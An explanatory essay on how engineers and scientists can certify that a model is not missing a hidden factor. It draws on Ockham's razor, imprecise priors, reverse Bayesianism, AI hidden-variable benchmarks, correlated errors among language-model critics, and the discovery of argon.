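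He argues that the razor helps in another way, by reducing the number of times investigators have to change their minds. In his example, a machine emits particles at irregular times. Investigators know that it will eventually stop, but not how many particles it will emit, and they have to settle on the right number in the end. Those who follow the razor always give the number seen so far, so they change their answer at most once for each particle.

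Suppose a bolder investigator answers "three" after seeing two particles. If no more appear, she must eventually go back to "two", or she will be wrong forever. If a third particle then appears, she has to return to "three". She has changed her mind twice, whereas someone who answered "two" until the third particle appeared has changed it once. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson extend the result to investigators who choose their answers partly at random.

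Kelly's approach also addresses the problem of language. Fitzpatrick (2013) explains how in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*. Suppose that emeralds are either always green or change once, at an unknown date, from green to blue. Investigators who start with "all green" will change their minds at most once. Those who start by predicting a change in 2050 may have to switch to "all green" when it doesn't happen, and then switch again if blue emeralds turn up later. Translating the theories into "grue" and "bleen" doesn't alter how many times the investigators change their minds.

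The result depends on which possibilities the investigators allow. If they allowed one change from grue to bleen instead of one from green to blue, the same counting would favour "all grue". Kelly's argument therefore doesn't depend on wording, but it still requires assumptions about what could happen.

The advice is still useful to the tank engineers. They can work with the clean model and add a contaminant when readings require one, so they don't build and discard models of contaminants that don't exist.

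### Certifying that nothing is missing

A safety certificate requires both a good working model and a judgement that the tank probably won't burst next summer. Kelly's argument doesn't support that judgement. He counts changes of mind, so withdrawing a scientific paper and rebuilding a factory after an explosion each count as one. He also says that extra complexity will become apparent eventually, but "not by any fixed time", so the contaminant could remain hidden for as long as the tank stays cool.

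Fitzpatrick presses this objection with an example from aviation, in which a theory agrees with ordinary aerodynamics about every past flight but predicts that airworthy aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Passengers boarding tomorrow need a reason to trust the ordinary theory's next prediction, and learning that people who prefer simple theories change their minds less often in the long run doesn't give them one.

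A defender of Kelly could reply that nobody has found a justification for induction that would provide this confidence, so efficiency is the best justification available. Fitzpatrick accepts that the problem is unsolved, but thinks an account of science must allow some confidence in predictions that people stake their lives on. He mentions the philosopher Elliott Sober's suggestion that where simplicity seems important, the justification often comes from specific background knowledge. This seems right for the aircraft. Engineers trust them because nothing known about air or metal would make the date matter, and they have no similar knowledge about an untested liquid at 85 °C.

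Simplicity once misled physicists about a case they hadn't properly tested. They assumed that the laws of nature are the same for a process and its mirror image, a principle called parity conservation. Experiments had confirmed the principle for electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force, but nobody had properly tested it for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Kelly and Genin (2014), in *Complexity, Ockham's Razor, and Truth*, observe that simplicity supported the principle so strongly that Lee and Yang won a Nobel Prize for work showing it was false. This one failure shows that a very natural extrapolation can be wrong, though not how often simplicity misleads people.

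Cautious engineers might try to avoid the problem by assuming almost nothing, replacing their single prior with a large set of priors and reporting only the range of probabilities it produces. If the set contains every possible prior, the range runs from 0 to 1 and no data will narrow it. The statistician Peter Walley proposed a slightly smaller set, called *near-ignorance*. It still gives the full range for the next observation before any data are collected, but data can then narrow that range.

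*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) proves that people who start out nearly ignorant about a variable often can't learn about it if they can't observe it directly. Its example is a medical test that sometimes gives a wrong result. If every result is possible whatever proportion of people are ill, the range of probabilities that the next person is ill stays at 0 to 1 however many people take the test, even if errors are extremely rare.

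A contaminant detector shows why. Suppose it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and either all of a company's tanks are contaminated or none are. Each clean result divides the odds in favour of "all" by 99, so three clean results divide them by about a million. A prior of a trillion to one in favour of "all" would still leave odds of about a million to one. More tests would overcome that prior, but a near-ignorant set also contains more extreme priors. With a perfect detector, a single clean result would rule out "all".

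This differs from the problem of inert factors because the detector's results are informative and the contaminant has already been named. Refusing to exclude extreme opinions is what prevents learning here. Piatti and colleagues suggest that researchers look for sets of priors that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance. Engineers can do something similar by stating the lowest and highest probabilities they consider reasonable.

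For example, they might agree that the probability of contamination in a particular tank lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10. One clean result from the detector would lower the top of this range to about 1 in 900, but another 3,000 successful runs below 70 °C would not lower it at all. If the certificate gives the whole range, an auditor can see how much depends on the prior. Giving only "1 in a million" would hide a disagreement that the tests had not settled.

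## Adding variables to a model, by method and by experiment

Engineers can argue about the probability of a contaminant only after somebody has thought of one. *Ontology expansion* means adding new variables or relations to a model's vocabulary. People and programs may look for a variable that would repair a misfit between model and data, or they may get the idea for one from somewhere other than the data. A search that starts from a misfit will never find an inert factor, because such a factor causes no misfit.

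### Starting from a misfit

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program that keeps a pool of candidate models, each with its own hidden variables and equations, and uses Bayes's theorem to weigh them against the data. The program then checks how well the best model predicts the measurements, and prompts a language model for new candidates only if the error is too large. Where possible, the prompt includes the existing models and their residuals. The program scores the proposals, drops the weakest and can repeat the process.

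The program also chooses its own experiments, which gives it a better chance of finding something unexpected. It favors experiments on which its candidate models disagree. Suppose two formulas for the pressure in the storage tank fit equally well up to 70 °C but differ at 85 °C. If the program can heat the tank that far, it will favor doing so to choose between the formulas, and will come across the contaminant by accident. If all the candidate models give the same pressure at 85 °C, the program has no reason to test that temperature.

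Other programs add a term when their rules become clumsy, a technique called *predicate invention*. Suppose a program has to learn what a grandparent is using only the terms "mother" and "father". It needs four rules, for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. If it invents a term that covers both mothers and fathers, it needs only one. An inert factor doesn't make the rules longer, so these programs won't invent a term for it either.

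Statistical methods that detect a hidden cause from its effects do not name it. *Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes having several language models name the hidden variable from the measured variables closest to it in the causal graph. A coordinating model guides the others towards a point where none could improve the answer by changing its approach alone. This could save a lot of work, but the final agreement is not equivalent to several independent opinions.

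Finding which of the listed variables matter is easier than finding one that is missing from the list. In the chemistry problems of *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), the AI system starts with a list of the seven quantities it can control and must determine which of them affect the reaction. Its vocabulary does not include any quantity outside that list.

### Candidates from outside the data

Chemical engineers have a method for finding hazards that does not depend on a misfit. In a *hazard and operability study*, a team goes through a plant's design part by part and combines each part with guide words such as "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as" and "other than". For the storage tank, "more temperature" leads the team to ask what would happen at 85 °C. "As well as", applied to the liquid, leads them to ask what else might be in it, and "other than" might make them think of another supplier.

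The team can ask these questions about a tank that has never had a problem, but the guide words don't supply the answers. If nobody on the team knows that certain impurities react when they get hot, the team may ask about impurities and conclude that they are harmless.

People from other fields can supply knowledge the team lacks. A chemist who has seen a runaway reaction in another factory may suspect one here. A doctor is more likely than an engineer to ask what the workers are breathing, and so to notice the harmful vapour. Such critics are useful mainly because their vocabulary differs from the engineers'.

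Naming a factor often makes a simple test for it possible, though it is not evidence that the factor exists. A laboratory can check a few grams of liquid for a particular contaminant, but it has no test for "anything else that might be wrong". Critics can keep naming factors indefinitely, however, so the engineers have to decide which to test. They will probably begin with those that could do great harm and are easy to check.

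### How probabilities should change when awareness grows

Suppose the tank's engineers have thought of three possibilities for next summer. They give a probability of 90 per cent to nothing going wrong, 8 per cent to a pump failure and 2 per cent to a stuck valve. A chemist then mentions a contaminant that could burst the tank. The engineers can't use Bayes's theorem to work out how much probability to move from the first three possibilities to this one, because the theorem applies only to possibilities that already have a probability.

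In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that they called *reverse Bayesianism*. When people rule out a possibility in the ordinary Bayesian way, they scale up the probabilities of the others and keep the ratios between them. Karni and Vierø suggest doing the reverse when a new possibility appears, so that for any two old possibilities A and B

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B).

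If the engineers assign the contaminant a probability of 10 per cent, the probabilities of the old possibilities fall to 81, 7.2 and 1.8 per cent. If they assign it 50 per cent, those probabilities fall to 45, 4 and 1 per cent. In both cases a pump failure remains four times as likely as a stuck valve. The rule allows either choice, so it does not determine the number that matters most for the certificate.

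The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that even the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, somebody sees their partner enter a close friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then another friend suggests that the pair may be planning a surprise birthday party. This should make an affair less likely relative to ordinary friendship, although the person had considered both possibilities from the start.

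Similarly, suppose the vaccine cold store's engineers gave the heat meter a 0.6 probability of being sound and had not considered that their model might be incomplete. When the meter reads 200 watts too high, they have to conclude that it is faulty. Then somebody mentions sunlight. The engineers decide they would have given it a probability of 0.1 and would expect it to produce about this discrepancy half the time. A faulty meter would produce it one time in twenty, as before. The two explanations now have weights of 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03 for sunlight with a sound meter and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for a faulty meter, so the probability that the meter is sound rises from 0 to 0.6. If the engineers had kept the old ratio between "sound" and "faulty", they would still be certain that the meter was faulty.

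A defender of the rule can reply that it applies only to fully described possibilities. "The meter is sound and nothing is missing" was impossible before anyone mentioned sunlight, and it still is. This restriction saves the rule, but the engineers then have to work out which of their earlier beliefs depended on nothing being missing. Steele and Stefánsson think people often can't clearly separate old beliefs from new ones in this way, and conclude that no general rule for conservative change exists. The rule still seems a sensible default when the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare, as with the pump and the valve.

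Another approach is to reserve some probability in advance for hypotheses that nobody has named yet. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists include a *catch-all hypothesis*, which is that none of the hypotheses they have named is true. Suppose the tank's engineers give the catch-all 5 per cent and the clean model 95 per cent. When the chemist names the contaminant, they can take its probability from the 5 per cent without changing the ratios between the other hypotheses.

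To update on 3,000 successful runs, the engineers need to know how probable those runs would be if some unnamed hypothesis were true, but the catch-all makes no definite predictions. If the clean model implies that every run succeeds, the probability of the catch-all after the tests could be anything from 0, if the unnamed hypothesis implied a failure, to 5 per cent, if it implied no effect below 70 °C. The chance of a burst next summer is also at most 5 per cent, the same figure the engineers started with.

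Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn accepted this in 2016 and developed a version of Bayesian reasoning that represents the catch-all by sets of probabilities instead of one invented number. When somebody proposes a new theory, their method splits the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all. This is more honest than assuming that the list is complete. But the engineers still need a reason to reserve 5 per cent rather than 1 or 20, and the best one available is probably a record of how often reviews of similar tanks have missed something important.

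### Restating the goal in the new vocabulary

A new variable can also make it unclear what the safety specification means. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and whose model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

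De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. If U gives the value of each old state and φ maps new states to old ones, a new state s has the value U(φ(s)). He chooses φ and a second map in the opposite direction so that, after translation, each model's predictions of the results of actions and the agent's observations match the other's as closely as possible. The choice of maps does not depend on the names of the states.

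He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map his program found in ten attempts matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle place about equally between the old model's two inner places. The translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

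The example is tiny, and de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also has a safety problem, because a goal translated in a way that preserves predictions still leaves out whatever the old goal left out. Suppose the tank's engineers add the harmful vapour to their model. Because the vapour has no effect on temperature, flow or pressure, the translation maps two new states that differ only in vapour to the same old state. The translated goal therefore gives both states the same value, even though the model now includes the vapour.

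A more detailed version of an old variable can also cause problems. Suppose the old specification limits "the temperature" to 75 °C, and a new model gives the top, middle and bottom of the tank separate temperatures. If the thermometer is in the middle, the map that best predicts its readings will apply the limit to the middle layer. But a reaction could start in a hotter layer at the top. To rewrite the limit properly, the engineers have to remember what it was for and then repeat the proof.

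### Experiments on AI systems that look for hidden variables

Researchers have recently built simulated worlds in which an AI system has to find a variable or mechanism that it hasn't been given. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes 80 such worlds in 20 fields, including ecology, mechanics and chemical reactions. The system receives a short description, a list of measured signals and a budget for experiments. It can change the starting conditions, disturb a variable, hold one fixed or use part of its budget to read the value of a hidden one. It then writes a program that describes the world, and a separate tool fits the numbers.

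The program passes if it predicts new experiments well, including much longer runs and conditions outside the ordinary range. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven language models each solved between 17 and 24.

Hidden variables went with much lower success. The table shows the results for worlds that follow exact equations over time, leaving out the networks.

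| Worlds and models | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No hidden variable, nine models | 96 of 135 (71%) |
| At least one hidden variable, nine models | 43 of 189 (23%) |
| Two or three hidden variables, nine models | 14 of 117 (12%) |
| 18 worlds with hidden variables, four models | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| The same 18 worlds and four models, with the hidden variables measured | 17 of 72 (24%) |
| No hidden variable, the same four models | 45 of 60 (75%) |

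When the test was repeated with everything measured, success roughly doubled but stayed far below 75 per cent. Most of the difficulty of the worlds with missing variables must therefore come from something other than finding those variables. Knowing how many variables are missing is also little use without equations for how they behave. Nine models made 162 attempts on the 18 worlds, and 69 of the final programs had the right number of hidden variables. Only 8 of those 69 passed, compared with 11 of the other 93.

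Of the 230 programs that passed, 25 had the wrong number of hidden variables. Accurate predictions, even under unfamiliar conditions, therefore don't prove that a model contains the right variables.

One failure closely resembles the storage tank case. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash was modelling two competing populations and revised its program until the error on its own experiments had fallen by 76 per cent. On the hidden tests, however, the error rose from 0.29 to 126, when passing required an error below 0.1. The revised equations made one population grow without limit once it passed a certain size, and the population had not reached that size in any of the relevant experiments. DeepSeek could judge its program only by how well it fit the data from its own experiments.

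Ji and colleagues also tested whether a mechanism from one world helps in another. Models that started with a correct program for a related world succeeded in 15 of 42 attempts, while models without one succeeded in 5 of 64. In a control world that lacked the shared mechanism, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. This is direct evidence that analogy can supply structure that a system might not find from the data, although the researchers chose the related worlds and made sure the analogy was good.

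In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Wiemann, Smith and colleagues asked eleven language models to discover the laws of 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. To pass, a model had to predict how particles would move and explain the law. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. The strongest models struggled most where they had to infer something hidden, such as invisible matter, different kinds of particle or an extra dimension.

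Two attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 on the same world, where the force regularly changes direction, show how much a system's findings depend on the conditions it tries. In one attempt, the model noticed that the particles' speeds rose and fell, so it measured them over longer periods and found the pattern. In the other, it settled on a constant law after looking at the start of the movement. It then ran experiments over even shorter periods, in which the force changed so little that the change had almost no effect on the results, and confidently submitted the wrong law.

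*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on designing drones that would survive a mission. The models could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, but they could inspect only the drones that came back. In some scenarios, a working antenna helps the enemy find the drone, so most of the drones that return have damaged antennas. A model that sees only those drones could wrongly conclude that the antenna should be stronger. The best model's designs survived 68.0 per cent of the time, compared with 78 to 85 per cent for the best possible designs, depending on the scenario. Only 5 to 7 per cent of attempts earned credit for explaining the hidden causes. The graders were other language models, which agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

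The experiment's software at first accidentally revealed the internal names of the scenarios, one of which included the words "deployment zone trap". In trials where a model had picked up the name, survival averaged 18.5 percentage points higher than after Chen and colleagues removed it. A good hazard checklist might provide similarly helpful hints, though its writers would not know which hint was the right one.

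The studies disagree about whether models are weaker at choosing experiments or at drawing conclusions from them. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, ran 3,802 trials with 13 models and attributed 94.5 per cent of the mistakes to the choice of experiments. Ji and colleagues found that in 55 per cent of failed attempts, the experiments a model had bought were good enough for the fitting tool to recover a working program, given the true structure. The tasks differ, and Ji and colleagues gave their models a large enough budget for two and a half to four adequate sets of experiments, so poor choices did less harm. A system with either weakness can leave out a variable.

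*Schema* (2026) presents a system that records what it learns about an unfamiliar environment as a program, which it tests and revises as it explores. Its developers claim that it is the first such system to match people at discovering how unfamiliar environments work. If other researchers confirm this, the low scores elsewhere may be partly due to how people used the models.

None of these experiments tests a strictly inert factor, meaning one that has no effect in any experiment the system can run. Ji and colleagues, for example, accepted a world only if experiments within the system's budget were enough to fit its true structure, so the system could discover every hidden mechanism. A system that solved all 80 worlds might still miss an inert contaminant.

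### AI systems as critics of a model

The idea for such a factor has to come from outside the data. One proposal is to have several AI systems criticise a model and list what it leaves out. If three critics each miss 30 per cent of the relevant factors, and their omissions are independent, the probability that all three miss a given factor is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. With ten such critics, it is about six in a million.

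Dalrymple and colleagues use the same arithmetic for safety components. If two components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². One possible application they mention is using an ensemble of different AI models to detect malicious inputs.

Now suppose that none of the critics can think of 10 per cent of the factors, perhaps because these appear nowhere in the systems' training data. Each critic still misses 30 per cent of all factors, so it misses two ninths (20/90) of the rest. If the critics' omissions among the rest are independent, three critics together miss 0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)³, or about 11 per cent of all factors. Adding more critics brings this closer to 10 per cent but never below it.

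The results from Ji and colleagues give some idea of how far real systems are from failing independently. If the nine models had failed independently at their observed rates, all nine would have failed on only about 2 of the 80 worlds. In fact, they all failed on 26. The best model solved 48 worlds, and the other eight together added only six more. Some worlds are harder than others, which is enough to produce this pattern, but some omitted variables are also harder to think of than others.

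Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 per cent on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33 and 13 per cent.

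Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and people choose them too. It is more worrying that accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. Choosing critics from different companies should therefore help a little, but most of the agreement would remain.

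*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation between two human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The models' correlation was just as high after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. But a forecast's error depends partly on the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Two people who correctly give a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads will always have identical errors. So the figure may exaggerate how much the models share blind spots.

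Both studies used older models than those now available and measured answers to questions that somebody had already asked. Failing to think of a variable is a different kind of error, and models might share it more or less often than they share wrong answers. For now, the safest assumption is that several language models are better than one, but by much less than the multiplication suggests. A chemist, a doctor and one language model would probably make a better panel than three language models.

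The critics' lists can also give an estimate of what they have missed, by a method called *capture–recapture*. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose one critic lists 12 omitted factors and another lists 10, with 8 in common. The second critic has found 8 of the first critic's 12, or two thirds. If it has found two thirds of all the factors, its 10 factors imply a total of 15. In general, the estimate is

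N = (n₁ × n₂) / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of factors on both. Here that is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The critics have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different factors, so it looks as if only one is missing.

The method assumes that the critics work independently and that every factor is equally easy to find. If both tend to notice the same obvious factors, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Even if there were another 20 factors that neither critic could think of, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 15.

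A small overlap is more informative. If the lists of 12 and 10 shared only two factors, the estimated total would be 60, and the critics would have found only 20 of them. Critics who think alike normally overlap more than independent ones, so the true total would probably be even higher. The engineers would then have a good reason to withhold the certificate, even without being able to name any missing factor.

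## Scientific practice and the historical record

A panel of critics can list only the factors that its members think of. But scientists have sometimes found a factor that nobody had thought of, often because somebody used a new instrument or obtained a familiar substance in a new way. These discoveries suggest an optimistic reply to the inert-factor argument, namely that if researchers keep changing their conditions and instruments, they will find hidden factors without having to guess them first.

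### What counts as observable

Laudan and Leplin gave the best-known version of this reply in 1991, when they attacked the claim that every theory has rivals with exactly the same observable consequences. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, sets out their three premises: what people can observe depends on the knowledge and instruments of the time, a theory usually needs auxiliary assumptions before it implies anything observable, and scientists drop some of these assumptions and add others over time.

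A theory's list of observable consequences can therefore grow. Two theories that match on everything observable today may differ on something that becomes observable next year, so Laudan and Leplin conclude that empirical equivalence holds only relative to a particular state of science. For example, models of the storage tank with and without the harmful vapour predict the same temperature, flow and pressure, but they predict different readings on a vapour detector, once someone invents one. A new auxiliary assumption can have the same effect without a new instrument. If a chemist discovers that the vapour turns copper green, the engineers can check for the vapour by examining a copper pipe that has been beside the tank for years.

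Laudan and Leplin also deny that a theory can be supported only by its own consequences. The theory of continental drift implies that the climate of every region has changed, and that the magnetism of rocks in each region points in a different direction from that of older rocks there. Measurements of the rocks support the theory and, through it, the claim about climate, although that claim on its own implies nothing about magnetism.

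Conversely, a theory may imply an observation that gives it no support. Suppose somebody claims that reading scripture causes puberty, and has 1,000 boys read it from age seven to sixteen. All of them reach puberty, as the theory predicts, but nobody would count this as evidence for the theory. Likewise, the tank's successful runs below 70 °C are not evidence against a contaminant.

Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, accept most of this reasoning but think it proves less than Laudan and Leplin claimed. They apply it to Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity, which make the same predictions. In their view, the argument shows only that science has tools that may eventually resolve such an impasse. That is enough to reject the claim that evidence can never settle the choice. But an engineer who must sign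 a certificate this month needs to know whether anyone has used those tools yet.

### The discovery of argon

Argon makes up almost 1 per cent of the air and hardly reacts with anything. The history of its discovery is a good test of when measurements can reveal a hidden factor, because the chemists and physicists involved published theirs.

In 1785, chemists knew nitrogen, which they called phlogisticated air, mainly as a gas that did not support fire or life and was not absorbed by several substances that absorb other gases. Cavendish, in *Experiments on Air*, doubted whether these negative properties were enough to show that it was a single substance. He suspected there might be "many different substances confounded together by us" under one name.

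To find out, he trapped air and extra oxygen above mercury in a bent glass tube and passed electric sparks through the mixture. The sparks made nitrogen combine with oxygen, and an alkaline liquid in the tube absorbed the product. He continued until the gas stopped shrinking, then absorbed the leftover oxygen. A small bubble remained, no more than 1/120 (about 0.8 per cent) of the original nitrogen, and he concluded that any second substance could make up no more than that fraction of the nitrogen.

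The bubble was probably at least partly argon, and his limit was slightly too low. Argon makes up about 1.2 per cent of what chemists then called nitrogen. It dissolves in water much more readily than nitrogen, so he may have lost some in the liquid.

Cavendish had asked the right question and collected most of the evidence needed to answer it, but a century passed before anyone took the work further. Chemists identified gases by their reactions, so they could easily take a residue that failed to react for nitrogen that the sparks had missed.

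The English physicist Lord Rayleigh came across argon while measuring the density of nitrogen. He removed the oxygen from air with ammonia and got consistent results, so he thought the work was finished. But he thought it wise to use more than one method, so he repeated the measurement with hot copper, expecting the same value. This time the gas was heavier by one part in a thousand.

In *Density of Nitrogen*, an 1892 letter to *Nature*, Rayleigh asked chemists for suggestions and described the explanations he had already checked. Leftover oxygen could account for the heavier gas only if it made up about 1 per cent, and a chemical test found none. Traces of hydrogen would make the lighter gas too light, but when he added hydrogen to the nitrogen, his apparatus removed it and the density stayed the same.

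Rayleigh told a public audience in *Argon* (1895) that he had regarded the discrepancy "only with disgust and impatience". But he had come to believe that an investigator should try to make a small discrepancy bigger rather than get rid of it. In the ammonia method, about one seventh of the nitrogen came from the ammonia and the rest from the air. He therefore replaced the air with pure oxygen, so all the nitrogen came from the ammonia. The discrepancy grew about fivefold, to half a per cent. He then prepared nitrogen from several other compounds and weighed each sample in the same glass globe.

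| Source of the nitrogen | Weight in the globe (grams) |
|---|---|
| Air, with the oxygen removed by hot copper | 2.3103 |
| Air, with the oxygen removed by hot iron | 2.3100 |
| Air, with the oxygen removed by an iron compound | 2.3102 |
| **Average for air** | **2.3102** |
| Nitric oxide | 2.3001 |
| Nitrous oxide | 2.2990 |
| Ammonium nitrite, purified at red heat | 2.2987 |
| Urea | 2.2985 |
| Ammonium nitrite, purified in the cold | 2.2987 |
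| **Average for compounds** | **2.2990** |

The averages differ by about 11 milligrams. The samples from air differ from one another by at most 0.3 milligrams, and those from compounds by at most 1.6, so measurement error could hardly explain the gap between the averages.

Rayleigh could not tell from the weights which gas was impure. At first he suspected that some molecules in the nitrogen from compounds had split into single atoms, which would make it too light. Chemists told him that such atoms would soon recombine, so he kept a sample for eight months and weighed it again. It had not become heavier. This left a heavy ingredient in the air as almost the only possibility. He asked a colleague whether anyone had checked that atmospheric nitrogen was all of one kind, and the colleague referred him to Cavendish's paper.

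Rayleigh repeated Cavendish's experiment with much stronger electrical equipment, while the chemist William Ramsay removed nitrogen from air by passing it over red-hot magnesium. Both were left with a gas that would not react, and Ramsay found it to be 19.9 times as dense as hydrogen. Nitrogen is 14 times as dense, so if the new gas makes up a fraction x of atmospheric nitrogen, then

1 + x(19.9/14 − 1) = 2.3102/2.2990,

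which gives x ≈ 0.012. A gas that is 42 per cent heavier than nitrogen and makes up 1.2 per cent of the mixture accounts for the whole discrepancy.

Another test used diffusion instead of chemical reactions. Rayleigh drew air through a chain of eight clay tobacco pipes inside a vacuum. Light gases leak through clay faster than heavy ones, and he collected only the small part of the air that had not leaked out. Nitrogen prepared from this part was heavier than ordinary atmospheric nitrogen, so atmospheric nitrogen had to be a mixture.

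### What argon shows about undetectability

Before Rayleigh changed the source of his nitrogen, argon was an inert factor in the strict sense. Every sample of air contained nearly the same proportion of it, so it added nearly the same weight each time. Another thousand weighings of air would have agreed just as well, making the wrong value look more secure. Finding more reactions that nitrogen resists would not have helped either. To this extent, argon supports the claim that tests within the observed conditions can't find such a factor.

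The case refutes the stronger claim that a factor that has escaped every test so far must be undetectable in principle. Argon has weight, and changing the source of the nitrogen once was enough to expose it. Rayleigh could do this without suspecting an unknown gas, because he had the habit of measuring the same thing in different ways and a balance accurate enough to register a difference of one part in a thousand.

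The history of argon is less reassuring about timing, because scientists took more than a century to explain Cavendish's bubble. The delay harmed nobody, since argon is harmless in the amounts people breathe. Historians can also describe only the hidden factors that somebody eventually found, so no list of successes can show what fraction of hidden factors scientists find, or how quickly.

Argon was also easier to detect than to classify. According to Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, the periodic table of 1895 seemed to have no room for it at its atomic weight. Some chemists wondered whether it was a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule. Ramsay eventually proposed a new family of elements.

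William Ramsay and Morris Travers found three more noble gases, neon, krypton and xenon, in the gas left after nitrogen was removed. Rayleigh had earlier compared the spectra of argon produced by the electrical and magnesium methods. He saw no difference and concluded that the two samples were the same gas or differed only in some minor ingredient. He was right, but the comparison could not show that either sample was pure, because both methods remove only gases that react and leave all the unreactive ones behind.

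### A different rival each time

The usual reply to Laudan and Leplin, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is that a theory can face a serious rival at every point in time even if no single rival lasts. The other inert gases in air are an example. After 1895, chemists could reject the theory that atmospheric nitrogen was pure, but their measurements fitted both the theory that argon was its only impurity and the theory that it also contained small amounts of other inert gases.

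In physics, new evidence could separate some rival theories more easily than others. *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity* (2023) describes rival theories of gravity that the classic tests could not separate but that modern ones conceivably could. This is the pattern Laudan and Leplin expected. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) presents dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, as a harder case. Scientists can normally separate two theories by testing them in a domain where their predictions differ, but for theories of dark energy, a domain that scientists can reach may be hard to find.

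Other rival theories may never become distinguishable in practice. *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (2016) compares theories in which a particle has no mass with theories in which it has a very small one. For example, standard physics treats particles of light as massless, but if they had a small enough mass, every prediction would change by less than anyone can measure. Better experiments could only lower the upper limit on that mass. These are serious physical theories, unlike Kukla's artificial rivals, but they are poor models for a safety problem because a mass too small to affect any feasible measurement is also too small to cause a failure such as a burst tank.

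### Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives

P. Kyle Stanford agrees with critics that nobody has shown that every theory has a perfect rival. He also accepts that today's theories fit the evidence better than any alternatives scientists have proposed. He worries instead about *unconceived alternatives*, theories that fit the present evidence well but that nobody has yet thought of. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill suspected that when two theories fit the known facts, there are probably a thousand more, equally possible, that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

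Stanford argues that when Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, the available evidence also supported Descartes's later mechanics, which nobody had thought of. The same happened when Newton's theory replaced Descartes's, and when modern theories replaced Newton's. He claims that in nearly every scientific field, scientists have typically believed the best theory they could think of until later work revealed a radically different one that the old evidence had supported about equally well. He infers that our own best theories probably have such alternatives too.

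He also has to show that earlier scientists failed to think of the later theories, rather than considering and rejecting them. One of his cases is Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin thought that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and build a similar part in the child. Darwin does not seem to have considered that parent and child might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material.

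A good enough record of alternatives that scientists missed in the past would be evidence that they are missing one now, even if nobody can name it. This answers Kitcher's demand that doubters first produce a rival theory. Similarly, somebody who has lost nine games of chess to a stronger player has good reason to expect to lose the tenth, without knowing which move will decide it. Stanford accepts that such evidence is fallible, and its strength depends on whether past and present cases are alike.

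Peter Godfrey-Smith replied in 2008 that although there may always be theories nobody has thought of, there may also always be observations nobody has thought of making that would distinguish between the theories under discussion. Rayleigh's second method was an example. This is a good reason to expect progress over a long period, but it doesn't guarantee that somebody will make the useful observation before an accident reveals the missing variable.

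Anjan Chakravartty, also writing in 2008, objected that scientists need not believe every part of a theory equally. If they believe only the parts with the strongest support, a new theory may leave those parts intact. Almost everything chemists had written about how nitrogen reacts remained true after they learned about argon. This is a good defence of scientific knowledge, but it isn't enough for a safety proof, because every equation in the tank's model could remain correct up to 70 °C and the contaminant could still burst the tank.

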